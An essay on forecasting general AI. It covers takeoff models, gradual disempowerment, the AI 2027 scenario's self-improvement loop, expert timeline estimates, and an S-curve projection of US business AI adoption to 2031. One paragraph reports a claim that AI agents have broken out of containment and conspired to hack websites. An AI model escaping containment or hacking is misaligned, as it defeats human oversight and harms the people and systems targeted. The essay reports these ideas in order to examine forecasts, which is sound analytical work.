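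Karnofsky's argument has some weak points. A success rate depends on how hard the predictions were, and general AI would change far more than the video calls that Asimov foresaw. Extra effort doesn't guarantee accuracy either, especially if a forecaster mainly wants to look respectable. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss forecasts of general AI, but it gives no reason to think they are too low, because a success rate doesn't show whether the failed predictions were too early or too late.

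### Gradual arrival

The engineer Eric Drexler described general AI as the purest example of a subtle technology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that it could consist of many separate services rather than a single agent. Companies would build each service for a limited task, such as translating a document or testing a program. Some services would help engineers develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could eventually do any intellectual work, but nobody could say exactly when they had reached that point.

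Companies now combine models with tools and teams of agents, as OpenAI did with the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. But Drexler expected more specialisation than has happened. A single large model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will build and sell a slightly worse one that changes it somewhat less. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. No four-year doubling has begun, so the prediction would almost certainly be wrong if output doubled within a single year before the end of 2030.

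*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers the risks of AI arriving gradually. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A firm that replaces its staff or a ministry that automates its decisions may be acting sensibly, but together such choices could leave people with little influence and no practical way to regain it.

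This can happen without anyone building a hostile machine, and no single event would warn people. That makes the forecast hard to test, because a critic can always say that the harm has not yet accumulated. Researchers could make the forecast more precise by choosing measures in advance, such as wages' share of national income.

People who doubted that AI would take over suddenly used to say there would be warnings first. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls the warnings he and his colleagues would have named twenty years ago, including AI agents that break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI that solves Millennium Prize problems. He thinks all of these have now happened, and criticises people who keep choosing new signs to wait for. His account relies on memory rather than written forecasts. If it is right, the sceptics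 were correct that warnings would come first, but several came within a few months of one another.

### Slow effects

Some researchers expect AI to become very capable soon but to change society slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an early version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so the term doesn't rule out enormous effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will.

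Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug needs three years of discovery and seven of trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to only 7.3. If regulators also halved the time for trials and approval, it would fall to 3.8. Kapoor and colleagues therefore criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and those who treat them as permanent. They want researchers to work out how to test drugs faster.

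Business surveys support this view so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

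The view that AI's effects will come slowly is least convincing for AI companies. They don't need a regulator's approval to change how they do research, and their staff are keen to use AI. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, the company's model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI research could therefore speed up greatly while hospitals and law firms hardly change.

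### Abrupt change

The best-known account of abrupt change is the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional company's AI agents take over its programming and then its research, and the company has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027.

This outcome depends on a feedback loop that researchers call a *software-only singularity*. Better AI finds more efficient ways to use the computers a company already has, which produces still better AI. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. If every doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research:

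time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (growth in research needed / 2)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the first five take about three years. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the first five take about 13 years. This calculation leaves out experiments, which need computing power that better software can't always replace.

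Kokotajlo debated this loop with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that the loop would keep going. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research in 2027 and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data will then disappear quickly.

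Kokotajlo's group has revised its dates several times, in both directions. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* had moved to late 2029, well after the date in the scenario. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the date forward to mid-2028, partly because the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, and cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to manage from three years to one. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

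In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in August. They admitted that nobody knew what task length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments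 deliberately slow down. They expect that a company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

Most of the group's methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. The group couldn't explain with confidence why its August model had been so wrong. It may be projecting a short burst of growth too far, as UUNET's managers did.

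Whether AI can automate research also depends on what kind of work research is. Patel argues that AI companies mostly need to find methods that measurably improve their models, which resembles the well-defined mathematics AI already does well. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between well-defined tasks and open-ended ones, and cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. The models in Epoch's test failed even though they could measure their results. This counts against Patel's argument, but those models were older than the best ones available when he wrote.

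### Current dates for general AI

Forecasters who work at AI companies tend to give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects general AI in two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for it: whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means roughly an AI that can do the intellectual tasks a typical person can. His view has changed little since a 2011 blog post in which he gave a probability distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028.

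| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best people | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | The intellectual tasks a typical person can do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
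| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI experts | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the difference comes from definitions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's milestone, in the last two rows, requires a commercially available system that beats professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of the panelists must agree that such a system exists. Legg could be right about 2027 even if AI didn't meet the panel's standard until the 2030s, because a system that matches a typical person might still be far worse than a good surgeon at diagnosis or a good lawyer at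 negotiation.

The panel's dates also depend on the assumption that general AI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, the median expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the assumption, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which linear interpolation between those two dates puts at around 2057.

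The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR reported on Anthropic. Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he changed his mind over about three months. If the panelists answered again now, many would probably give earlier dates.

Erdil disagrees with Patel and Kokotajlo mainly about the feedback loop. He still expects rapid progress, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027 and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those predictions are a better test of his approach than his 2040 date, because anyone can check them within about a year.

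### How to make a forecast that people can check

A forecaster should separate what AI will be able to do from what it will cost, how many people will use it and what will change as a result. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that by 2030 AI can prepare company accounts as well as a good accountant. If it can, they give an 80% chance that it will be cheaper than an accountant. If it is cheaper, they think there is a 50% chance that most firms will use it by then, and if most firms do, a 30% chance that the number of accountants will have fallen by a fifth. The chance of that whole sequence is:

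0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 8.4%

A forecaster can consistently think a capability is likely and a particular route from it to job losses unlikely. Giving separate estimates also lets others see which one was wrong. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says people are wrong to think a current system such as GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

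Trends are more reliable if they have lasted for years and several people have measured them. When recent growth is faster than the long-run trend, a forecaster can project both and treat the gap as part of the uncertainty. A forecaster can also test a forecast by calculating what it would require, as a sceptic could have done with UUNET's claim about internet traffic.

### AI use among American businesses in 2031

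The Census Bureau's surveys show how strongly an adoption forecast depends on its assumed ceiling. Only readings from the same question are comparable, and the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 and again in October 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the Bureau to make the October change, which replaced AI with "Super Intelligence or SI" in the question to businesses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists 24 national readings from before the October change. They rise from 17.3% of businesses in the period ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the period ending 4 October 2026.

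The formula for an S-curve can be rearranged so that the data should lie on a straight line:

ln(share / (K − share)) = r(t − t0)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and K, r and t0 are again the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. The forecaster chooses K, calculates the left-hand side for each of the 24 readings and finds the best-fitting line by least squares. Three ceilings give these results:

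| Ceiling | Growth rate per year | Midpoint | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | April 2026 | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| 70% | 0.56 | December 2027 | 33% | 43% | 63% |
| 100% | 0.50 | Early 2029 | 34% | 46% | 79% |

The three curves fit the data about equally well. Over the period of the data they are never more than 0.2 percentage points apart, while some readings lie almost a full point from all of them. By October 2031 the highest and lowest forecasts differ by 40 points, mostly because the curves assume different ceilings.

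Other evidence makes a 40% ceiling look too low. With that ceiling, growth should have peaked in April 2026, but it has sped up since. Averaged in successive groups of six, the readings rose by 1.0 point, then 1.9, then 2.5. Willison found that use had already reached 40.7% in firms with at least 250 employees, but only 23.3% in those with one to four. Small firms make up most of the total, so the overall share could still level off near 40%.

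Fitting only the twelve readings from May onwards raises the 2031 forecast to 67% with the 70% ceiling and to 89% with the 100% ceiling. That fit gives more weight to the recent acceleration, which may not last.

A forecaster can record this uncertainty by giving each ceiling a probability. With 20% on the lowest, 50% on the middle one and 30% on the highest, the average forecast for October 2031 is 63%. The average alone doesn't show the 20% chance that use stops near 40%, so the forecaster should publish the probabilities as well.

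Businesses forecast 28.2% use for about June 2027, slightly below the three curves' values of 28.6%, 29.9% and 30.3%. These figures are too close to tell apart with one survey. Use well above 35% by October 2028 would be strong evidence against the 40% ceiling. Telling the other two curves apart will take longer, because even in October 2029 their values are 51% and 58%, a gap that a modest change in the growth rate could explain.
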